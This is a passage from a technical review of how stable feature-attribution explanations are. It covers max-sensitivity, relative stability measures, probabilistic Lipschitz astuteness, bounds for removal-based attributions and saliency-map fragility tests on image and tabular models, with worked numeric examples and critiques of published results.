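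Yeh and colleagues link max-sensitivity to the Lipschitz ratio with a simple bound. If the explanation changes by at most $L$ per unit of input within the ball, it can't change by more than $rL$ in total:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) \le r L$$

The nearly straight model $f(x) = x + \sin(100x)/100$ can be used to check the bound on max-sensitivity. Its gradient has Lipschitz constant 100, so the bound is 1 for $r = 0.01$. At $x = \pi/200$ the gradient is 1, and moving $x$ by 0.01 changes it to 0.16 or 1.84, depending on the direction. The max-sensitivity at this point is therefore $\sin(1) \approx 0.84$.

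| Radius | Bound $rL$ | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity, uniform neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.62 |

The bound is nearly exact for tiny radii but useless for large ones, because this gradient never differs from its starting value by more than 1, however far the input moves.

To estimate max-sensitivity on real models, Yeh and colleagues draw random inputs from the ball, explain each one and keep the largest change. They did this for randomly selected images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They also applied SmoothGrad's averaging to the gradient-based explainers. Each cell in the table gives the max-sensitivity without this smoothing, then with it. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

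| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation × input | 0.58 → 0.29 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP, unsmoothed | 0.35 | 0.93 | – |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing reduced sensitivity for every explainer on every dataset, but their scores for gradient × input on CIFAR-10 are the same to two decimals with and without smoothing. In their results, KernelSHAP, which perturbs inputs, is less sensitive than the unsmoothed gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that explainers that perturb inputs did worse than those that use gradients, so the ranking of the two types depends on the explainer and the measure.

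Smoothing works because the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation can't exceed the average of the plain explanation's max-sensitivities at the surrounding points. In the sine example, averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 turns $1 + \cos(100x)$ into roughly $1 + 0.14\cos(100x)$, and max-sensitivity at $r = 0.01$ drops from 0.84 to 0.11. The smoothed gradient is then a poor description of the slope at one exact point and a better one of the slope nearby. Sarpong and Commey see the real tension here, between fidelity to the model at $x$ and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. (An explainer that returns the same vector for every input scores a perfect 0, as Yeh and colleagues themselves point out.)

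### Choosing the perturbation

Max-sensitivity never decreases as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. Published radii vary. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) uses $r = 0.1$ on MNIST, compares the sets of the 20% most relevant pixels, and gets scores from 0.20 to 0.85 for nine explainers. *Explainability in action*, an evaluation on tabular healthcare data, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every feature.

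The choice of norm also affects the measured sensitivity. *Explainability in action* sums the absolute changes in all the attributions and deliberately doesn't divide by the number of features. If each of 100 attributions changes by 0.01, this sum is 1, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 and the largest single change is 0.01. The study found similar results with Euclidean distance, which is reassuring for comparisons of explainers on the same records, but a dataset with more features would still tend to get a higher total. For changes to the input, image researchers usually limit the change in each pixel separately, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did.

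The choice between sampling perturbations at random and searching for the worst one matters more as the number of features grows. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, show why with the model $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. For a small input change $\delta$, the gradient changes by a fraction proportional to $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose each of 784 pixels moves by $\varepsilon$ and every weight has size 1/28, so that $w$ has length 1. If every pixel moves in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta = 28\varepsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the movements cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ typically has size $\varepsilon$. Testing only a few random perturbations will therefore badly underestimate the worst case for this model.

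Measuring the average change in a saliency map under realistic noise is sometimes appropriate. Scanner noise, for example, isn't chosen to change the map as much as possible, so the average is closer than the worst case to what a radiologist will see. The worst case matters when somebody has a reason to manipulate the explanation.

Many tests also require the perturbed input to keep its predicted class. Yeh and colleagues' definition doesn't, so an explanation method scores worse under it for correctly reflecting a change in the model's decision. The condition is fairly weak, because the predicted class can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51. DFKI's catalogue includes metrics that require similar logits, the raw class scores from which the probabilities are computed. The explanation can still change greatly when the class stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues compared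 the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be orthogonal.

### Should perturbed inputs resemble real data?

Random noise can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training hasn't constrained the model's behaviour. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data points that lie on a rolled-up sheet. Adding noise in all directions puts many of the new points in the gaps between the layers.

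One study compared two ways of generating neighbours, which are slightly altered copies of a record. The first adds Gaussian noise to numerical features and occasionally swaps a categorical value for another chosen at random. The second groups the validation data into clusters of about ten records and represents each cluster by its most central member, the medoid. It then picks one of the medoids nearest to the record's own cluster and, by default, moves the record's numerical features about 5% of the way towards it. Each categorical value has a 5% chance of being replaced by the medoid's. Both methods generate 100 neighbours and discard any whose prediction differs from the original record's. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the remaining neighbours' explanations.

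Vascotto and colleagues tested neural networks on eight tabular datasets, using DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network), Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and combinations of the three. They report that the data-like neighbours consistently gave higher robustness scores. However, they had already listed this as a property a good robustness measure should have, so it can't count as evidence that the data-like neighbours are better. The schemes also differ in how much they change the input, because a random swap always alters a categorical value, while copying the medoid's value often leaves it the same.

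Their separate validation is more informative. They trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset and assumed that the networks would agree more often on records with robust explanations. They then computed an AUC, which here is the probability that a record on which the networks agree has a higher robustness score than one on which they disagree. Chance is 0.5. These are the averages over the three networks, for the combination of explainers that Vascotto and colleagues prefer:

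| Dataset | Data-like neighbours | Random neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cancer | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| White wine | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ocean | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The eighth dataset, on mushrooms, gives no result because the networks never disagreed. Data-like neighbours do better on five of the other seven datasets, though sometimes only slightly, and random neighbours do clearly better on the census data. The argument for realistic perturbations still seems right to methodologists who care about ordinary use, but these results support it only weakly.

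A record can have a high robustness score while similar records have low ones, so Vascotto and colleagues also predict each record's robustness from its neighbours in the validation set and compare the prediction with the measured score. With a threshold of 0.80 on the census data, 63.4% of test records passed on both scores, 29.5% failed on the measured score, and 7.1% passed on the measured score but had a predicted score below the threshold. They label this last group "uncertain" and advise a closer look.

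### Comparing rankings and pictures

Three common alternatives to vector distance come closer to what users notice when they read only the top few features or glance at a heatmap. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the features and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that stay in the top $k$. For images, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and spatial pattern of two heatmaps and equals 1 if they are identical.

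These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose six features have the attributions in the first row, and a small change to the input gives either the second row or the third:

| Explanation | Attributions | Distance from original | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.49, 0.010, 0.009, 0.008, 0.007 | – | – | – |
| Order reshuffled | 0.49, 0.50, 0.007, 0.008, 0.009, 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.37 | 100% |
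| Everything doubled | 1.00, 0.98, 0.020, 0.018, 0.016, 0.014 | 0.70 | 1 | 100% |

In the reshuffled explanation, four features that hardly matter have changed places, and rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of important features. This is a particular problem for images, where thousands of background pixels have attributions near zero. Distance, like the Lipschitz ratio, depends on the scale of the attributions, so it can be large even when their relative sizes stay the same. For example, a small perturbation to the input of the model $g(w \cdot x)$ multiplies the whole gradient by one factor.

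Rank-based scores can also be misread because of their scale. Vascotto and colleagues state that their average correlation lies between 0 and 1, but Spearman's coefficient can be negative, and so can its average. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* averages the correlation over six changes that shouldn't affect a diagnosis, such as slight blur and JPEG compression, then adds 1 and halves the result. On that scale, two unrelated maps score 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate stability.

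### Changing the map without changing the label

Ghorbani and colleagues showed early on that explanations can change drastically while the prediction stays the same. They used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to explain the predictions of SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They took the absolute value of the attributions and divided each map by its total, so that only relative importance counted. They measured changes in the maps by rank correlation and by the overlap of the 1,000 most important pixels.

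As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by a fixed amount. Their attacks took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the attribution maps of the original and altered images. They kept the image with the largest difference that the network still gave its original label. One attack lowered the importance of the original top pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and gives the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a smooth approximation of the network, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

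Even random changes of 8 levels, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, reduced the average top-1,000 overlap to below 30% for all three explainers. The attacks were far more effective, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them. A third attack was designed to move the map's focus to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus to a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck.

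The 30% figure overstates how much the maps visibly changed. When Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far the centre of mass moved, they found that random noise changed small patches of the maps but had little effect on their overall shape. This measure matched their visual impression better than rank correlation or top-1,000 overlap did. Overlap counts a highlighted pixel as lost even if the pixel next to it takes its place. The attacks changed the maps by all three measures, so the demonstration of worst-case fragility doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network and say that the explainers correctly compute its gradients at both the original and perturbed inputs.

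### Medical images under compression and noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar attack to newer networks and also tested the kinds of damage that images suffer in ordinary use. The images were retinal scans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, all at 224 × 224 pixels. The study tested eight explainers on four convolutional networks and two other explainers on four vision transformers.

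To test ordinary damage, they reduced the contrast of every test image, compressed it as a JPEG or added speckle noise. To test the worst case, they attacked 100 images per explainer, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range and requiring the prediction to stay the same. They compared maps by Euclidean distance, SSIM and a new measure, spatial agreement. To compute spatial agreement, they averaged each pixel with its immediate neighbours, rescaled both maps so that each summed to 1, and subtracted the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions, from 1. The averaging makes the score fall less when a highlight moves only to an adjacent pixel.

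The results for JPEG compression of the skin images show how much the verdict on robustness depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ produces a coarse heatmap from a convolutional layer. Each pair of numbers gives the Grad-CAM++ score first and the SmoothGrad score second.

| Network | Spatial agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 25.9 / 9.6 |
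| DenseNet121 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.63 | 38.2 / 8.3 |
| VGG16 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 47.1 / 5.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 57.7 / 5.5 |

Repetto and colleagues report that, under ordinary damage, Grad-CAM++ did better on agreement and SSIM and SmoothGrad did better on distance. This oversimplifies the SSIM results, since Grad-CAM++ scored higher in only seven of the twelve combinations of three kinds of damage and four networks. Its large distances may partly reflect the style of its maps, because a broad highlighted region contains many pixels that change together.

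The two measures also conflict on the transformers. Under JPEG compression on a standard vision transformer, the explainer LibraGrad had an agreement of 0.79 and an SSIM of 0.42, while AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, had 0.59 and 0.76. AttnLRP's agreement on the same network was higher under attack, at 0.87. The attack was the worst case only among changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and compression had no such limit.

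The type of damage also matters. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ had an agreement of 0.94 after contrast reduction, 0.83 after compression or speckle noise, and 0.62 under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from images, found that moderate Gaussian noise lowered the rank correlation between maps for every network except ResNet-18, while the maps were steadier under blur.

Repetto and colleagues held the prediction fixed only in the attacks. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on the skin images from 0.91–0.93 to 0.72–0.83, depending on the network. At least 10 to 21% of the images must therefore have received a different prediction, and the map should change when the diagnosis does. Contrast reduction is the cleaner test because it lowered accuracy by no more than about three points for any network.

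SmoothGrad's scores are also oddly uniform. With ResNet50, its average distance was 9.5 after contrast reduction and under attack, and 9.6 after compression and speckle noise, while the distance for Grad-CAM++ ranged from 9.3 to 50. Such different kinds of damage are unlikely to change SmoothGrad's maps by the same amount. Much of the distance probably comes from the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. Comparing two SmoothGrad runs on the same undamaged images would show how much.

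## Separating the model's instability from the explainer's

An explanation that changes sharply between two similar inputs may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that treats the two inputs differently. The Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity can't distinguish these cases, because they use only the inputs and the explanations, not how the model processed the inputs.

### Why a faithful explanation may have to change

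The argument for blaming the model has four steps:

1. A faithful explanation reflects what the model actually computes for an input.
2. A model can compute its output in different ways for two very similar inputs, even if it predicts the same class for both.
3. Faithful explanations of those two inputs therefore differ.
4. A stability score counts that difference against the explanation, so a bad score may describe the model.

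*ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree that splits first on its second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. Suppose the bank's tree splits at three years in the job, then uses missed payments for applicants below three years and income for those above. The bank might refuse applicants with 2.99 and 3.01 years for different reasons, and giving both the same explanation would mislead at least one of them.

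Step 2 is a claim about real models, and Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) support it in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* with a small neural network trained on two-dimensional data. They moved test points slightly without changing the predicted class, and some of the moved points had hidden-layer values far from the original point's and close to those of the other class. The network's internal state can therefore change a lot while its prediction stays the same, although a change in internal state isn't always a change in the reasons for the prediction.

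Step 1 is more open to dispute, because people want explanations for different purposes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves, using the example of an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in different images. They think the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels if somebody is debugging the model and wants to find everything that influenced the output. If the aim is to understand the phenomenon as well as the model, they want the explanation to include only what the model uses consistently across similar inputs. The explanation should then be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so.

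Their answer for debugging seems right. The other half is harder to accept, because an explanation more robust than the model has to leave out something that affected the output. A scientist studying a disease may accept that loss, but a refused loan applicant shouldn't have to, since the bank acted on the model's actual output, including any erratic part of it. *ExSum* makes a milder case for robustness. It accepts that robustness generally conflicts with correctness, but points out that people find erratic behaviour harder to understand because it has fewer patterns that generalise.

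*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the conflict as an optimisation problem, in which the task decides how much weight robustness gets. A stripped-down version has two neighbouring inputs at which the model's true slopes are 0 and 2. The explainer picks attributions $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$a^2 + (b - 2)^2 + w(a - b)^2$$

With $w = 0$, it returns the true slopes. With $w = 1$, it returns 0.67 and 1.33, which are a third as far apart as the true slopes, but each is wrong by 0.67. Whether the smaller gap justifies the error depends on the reader.

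*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this trade-off inevitable when the model itself is too sensitive, and considers a sensitive explanation of a robust model the more interesting case. There, the explainer is the likely source of the instability. Infidelity measures the gap between the output change that an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst infidelity near the input is at least the difference between the two sensitivities. Suppose cutting income by three thousand lowers the score by 0.03 for each of two similar applicants, but the explanations predict a drop of 0.06 for one and none for the other. Both predictions are then off by 0.03.

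*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, and that their common themes should tell evaluators something about the model. But this relies on robust interpretations being generally faithful, which is the very point in dispute. (A constant explanation is perfectly robust.)

### Relative stability

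Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a stability measure should take the model's behaviour into account. They propose three, all with the same numerator, the proportional change in the explanation:

$$N(x, x') = \left\|\frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p$$

The division here is feature by feature, and the bars stand for a $p$-norm, which for $p = 2$ is Euclidean length. Relative input stability (RIS) divides $N$ by the proportional change in the input:

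$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative representation stability (RRS) uses the proportional change in a hidden layer $h_1$ instead, and relative output stability (ROS) uses the plain change in the logits $h_2$:

$$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{h_1(x) - h_1(x')}{h_1(x)}\right\|_p,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\right)}, \qquad \text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\bigl(\|h_2(x) - h_2(x')\|_p,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

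The maximum covers only neighbours with the same predicted class, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. RRS requires access to the network's internals, while ROS needs only its outputs.

Proportional changes let researchers compare explainers whose scores have very different sizes, but they give tiny attributions a large influence on the result. Suppose the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) and the attributions move from (0.5, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.03). The second attribution has tripled, so its proportional change is 2, while the input has changed by 0.01. RIS is therefore $2/0.01 = 200$, while the plain Lipschitz ratio is $0.02/0.01 = 2$. The table compares this with an equally large change in the bigger attribution. Its last column divides the length of each change by the length of the original vector,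 instead of dividing feature by feature.

| Attributions after the change | Lipschitz ratio | RIS | Ratio of whole-vector changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.03) | 2 | 200 | 5.7 |
| (0.52, 0.01) | 2 | 4 | 5.7 |

The feature that hardly matters to the reader determines RIS almost entirely.

ROS has the same numerator, but its denominator, the change in the logit, is more likely to be close to zero. ROS is 200 if the logit in this example moves by 0.01, and 20,000 if it moves by 0.0001. The loan model shows that even a good explanation can have a very large ROS. Giving the refused applicant two thousand more income and one thousand more debt moves two attributions by 0.02 each but leaves the score unchanged. $N$ is 0.21 and RIS is an unremarkable 3.1, but ROS is $0.21/\varepsilon_{\min}$, or about 2,100 if the experimenter sets $\varepsilon_{\min}$ to 0.0001. The attribution correctly reflects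 two changes that cancel out, but its ROS depends on a constant the experimenter chose to prevent division by zero.

RIS also depends on where each feature's scale has its zero. Suppose an applicant's income is 41 thousand, with an income entry of +0.01 in the explanation, and raising the income to 42 thousand doubles that entry. The income has risen by 1/41, so RIS is 41. If the bank standardises income with its mean of 40 and standard deviation of 20, the same raise takes the income value from 0.05 to 0.10, and RIS is 1. The proportional change is undefined for a feature whose value is exactly 0, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the denominator as a whole.

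RRS comes closest to the original argument, since it penalizes a change in the explanation less when the hidden layer has also changed. But it does this even when the change in the hidden layer is irrelevant to the prediction. If a developer adds a hidden unit that varies sharply with the input but has zero weight in the output layer, RRS improves even though the network's predictions stay the same.

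Agarwal and colleagues link the three measures with two inequalities:

$$\text{RIS} \le L_1\,\frac{\|h_1(x)\|}{\|x\|}\,\text{RRS}, \qquad \text{RRS} \le L_2\,\|h_1(x)\|\,\text{ROS}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the Lipschitz constants of the hidden and output layers. The idea is that the hidden layer can change by at most $L_1$ times the change in the input, so dividing by the change in the hidden layer can't make the result much smaller. In the proof, however, a proportional change is one vector's length divided by another's. The definitions divide feature by feature, so the first inequality can fail under the definitions as written. For example, if a hidden layer subtracts 0.99 from the second feature and leaves the first alone, then $L_1 = 1$. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) is a proportional change of 0.01. The hidden values go from (1, 0.01) to (1, 0.02), a proportional change of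 1. RIS is therefore 100 times RRS, while the inequality allows at most 0.71 times.

Their 2022 experiment found no violations. They used three datasets: German bank clients (1,000 records), defendants released on bail (18,876) and US census records (48,842). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, drew 100 test records, and made 50 perturbed copies of each record. They tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, with random scores as a control. Agarwal and colleagues call the theoretical bounds on RIS tight, but the bounds were on average 233% higher than the measured values, or more than three times as large.

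SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations by RRS and ROS, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average. That lead is hard to interpret because the plots show logarithms of the scores, and a 12.7% difference in a logarithm is not a 12.7% difference in the score. SmoothGrad may also have benefited from averaging gradients over noise of the same nominal size, 0.05, as the noise that perturbed the records. Median RIS was lower than median RRS and ROS for every explainer, but the three measures divide by different quantities, so this doesn't show that explanations are steadier with respect to inputs.

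### How much instability a smooth model allows

Another approach is to prove how unstable explanations can get for a model of known smoothness. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define the astuteness of an explainer as the probability that two random inputs at most $r$ apart satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with constant $\lambda$:

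$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\bigl(\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\| \;\bigm|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\bigr)$$

Astuteness lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The refused applicant's four neighbours in the bank's files had ratios of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. Over these four pairs, astuteness is 0.75 for $\lambda = 0.05$ and 1 for $\lambda = 0.10$. A single pair with a large ratio has a limited effect on astuteness, but it can determine a maximum on its own.

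Khan and colleagues describe the model in the same way. It is probabilistically Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance for at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of nearby pairs. They then prove guarantees for three kinds of explainer, with $d$ features and Euclidean distance:

| Explainer | What it does | $\lambda$ | Guaranteed astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact values | Averages the effect of adding a feature to subsets of the others | $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ | $1 - \beta$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$ |
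| CXPlain, occlusion | Removes one feature and records the change in output | $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ | $1 - \alpha$ |
| RISE | Averages the output over random subsets that include the feature | $\sqrt{d}\,L$ | 1, if every nearby pair meets the model's limit |

If each output changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, the difference between two outputs changes by at most twice that. A Shapley value averages such differences, so it has the same limit. For the vector of all $d$ Shapley values, the limit is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The loan model has $L = 0.104$, the length of its weight vector, so the theorem guarantees full astuteness at $\lambda = 0.42$, while the true constant is 0.10. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the guaranteed $\lambda$ is 56 times $L$.

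The theorems assume that explainers remove a feature by setting it to zero. A bank may have no applicants with zero income, and a model that is smooth for real applicants may not be smooth at zero income. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues therefore assume that the data distribution also covers inputs with zeroed features, and $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ only if such inputs are rare. They state that explainers which remove one feature need no extra assumption, but this looks mistaken because these explainers also run the model on inputs with a zeroed feature.

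Experiments by Khan and colleagues give good evidence that stability scores partly measure the model. They trained the same four-layer network with a strong, weak or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With a stronger limit, every explainer reached full astuteness at a smaller $\lambda$, although only the model had changed. However, they set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as near, which seems too many for a measure of local stability.

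Across seven datasets and four types of classifier, measured astuteness was never below the predicted minimum, but the gap between them, averaged over a range of $\lambda$, varied from 0.003 to 0.761. The bound is too loose to rank explainers. RISE has the smallest guaranteed $\lambda$, yet in Khan and colleagues' comparison it was consistently the least astute, and CXPlain the most. They also compared astuteness with published RIS scores for SHAP and LIME and reported that the two measures generally agree. In their results, though, the same explainer scored better on both measures in five of eight cases, when four would be expected by chance.

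They also describe an instability that comes from LIME itself. LIME for tabular data can first sort each feature's values into bins. With many samples, two inputs in the same bins then get identical explanations. Two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations however close they are, and making the model smoother doesn't remove that jump.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, object that astuteness depends on an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$. Their normalised astuteness raises $\lambda$ until every pair satisfies the inequality, rescales the axis so that this value becomes 1, and takes the area under the curve. Since the curve shows the share of pairs with a ratio of at most $\lambda$, the area has a simple formula:

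$$\text{normalised astuteness} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean ratio}}{\text{largest ratio}}$$

This makes the score independent of units, but also of the overall level of instability, because an explainer whose ratios are all a hundred times larger gets the same score. Worse, a single very unstable pair can raise the score. The ratios 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 give 0.60, but changing the largest to 10 raises the score to 0.75. If all four ratios were equal, the score would be 0.

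Simpson and colleagues report scores of 0.95 to 0.97 for SHAP on MNIST and 0.68 to 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. By the formula, SHAP's typical ratio is further below its own maximum than Integrated Gradients' is, but the scores don't measure which explainer changes more. Some of their figures for a small test problem also conflict. They give SHAP a mean local Lipschitz estimate of 0.04 and a mean average ratio of 0.76, but the local Lipschitz estimate is the maximum of the same ratios, so the average can't exceed it.

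They also prove astuteness bounds for other explainers, but assume an infinitely differentiable model, which excludes the ReLU networks in their experiments. For SmoothGrad, $\lambda$ is $2L$ divided by the smallest distance between any two inputs. If $L = 1$ and the closest two records are 0.001 apart, that allows a ratio of 2,000, and if inputs can be arbitrarily close, there is no finite bound. The bounds for Integrated Gradients and LIME divide by the same distance. The proof for LIME also limits changes in the local linear model's predictions, although the explanation consists of that model's coefficients.

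### Bounds for removal-based attributions

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a more general theory of explainers that remove features. An explainer can replace a removed feature with a fixed baseline value, with values from random records (marginal removal), or with values that are typical given the features it has kept (conditional removal). For a change of input, they prove

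$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x')\|_2 \le G \cdot H \cdot \|x - x'\|_2$$

$G$ depends on how the explainer removes features, and $H$ on how it combines the resulting outputs. $H$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for Shapley values, for leave-one-out methods such as occlusion, and for Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally. It is $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE. (Another inequality in the paper lowers the factor to 2 for Banzhaf values, regardless of the number of features.)

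With baseline or marginal removal, $G$ is the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, which must hold for the whole input space. Conditional removal gives $G = L + 2BM$, which also assumes that the model's output never exceeds $B$ in size and that the distribution of the removed features changes no faster than a rate $M$ as the kept features change. For independent standardised features, $M$ is 0. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M = 1.54$. With $L = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, $G$ then rises from 0.1 to about 3.2. In their tests on synthetic data with known constants, the bounds held and conditional removal did produce the largest changes.

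For a change of model, the corresponding theorem is

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\|_2 \le H \cdot \|f - f'\|_\infty$$

where the last term is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With baseline or marginal removal, it covers every possible input. With conditional removal, it covers only inputs that can occur in the data.

Two models can agree on all real data and disagree elsewhere. Lin and colleagues constructed two logistic regressions on four features, with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), for data in which the first two features are always equal. The models make identical predictions on this data. Baseline and marginal removal can still give them very different attributions, because these methods create inputs in which the first two features differ. Conditional removal gives both models nearly the same attributions, but it does this by splitting credit between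 those two features, so the feature each model ignores gets some. A user who wants to know which features the model uses may therefore prefer baseline or marginal removal, even though their attributions are less stable.

The theorems help to show whether instability comes from the model or the explainer. The noisy loan explanations had a ratio of about 5 at a distance of 0.01. Exact Shapley values for a model with $L = 0.104$ can't have a ratio above 0.42, so most of the measured ratio must come from the explainer's sampling. Likewise, if exact attributions for one applicant differ by 0.2 between two versions of the model, the versions must give scores at least 0.05 apart for some input, though that input may not resemble any real applicant.

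This requires a reliable upper bound on $L$, which takes a lot of computation for realistic networks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too conservative because they rely on the worst behaviour anywhere in the input space. A measured ratio below the bound therefore doesn't rule out either the model or the explainer as the source of instability. Gradient explainers need a separate theory because their stability depends on how fast the gradient changes, and even a nearly linear model can have a gradient that changes quickly.

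The practical advice is to train smoother models. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so tends to lower $L$. On a wine-quality dataset and three image datasets, stronger weight decay made attributions change less under the same perturbations. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the datasets, but strong weight decay could lower it on the fourth, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

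They also tested for the opposite fault in an explainer, which is giving much the same explanation after the model changes. As they replaced more of a network's trained weights with random ones, removal-based attributions lost their correlation with the originals. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input showed the fault on the wine network, where their attributions still had a correlation of around 0.5 with the originals after every layer was random.

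### Choosing neighbours by the model's output

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) still measure how much the explanation changes between similar inputs, but they redefine which inputs count as similar. They argue that an explainer's robustness should not depend on how well the model was trained, and that adding small random noise is a poor way to find inputs the model treats as similar. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused a network to misclassify about half the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%.

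Their definition requires similar inputs to be close in two ways:

$$S = \bigl\{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho\bigr\}$$

$F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average change in the explanation over such inputs:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \in S}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|_2$$

Lower values are better. Kiourti and colleagues find the inputs by training a separate generative adversarial network for each image they want to explain. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the "real" data, which is about 1,500 copies of the image being explained. Extra terms in the generator's training objective concern the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

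They trained an accurate and an inaccurate model for each of three datasets, stopping the inaccurate ones after one or two passes through the training data:

| Data | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

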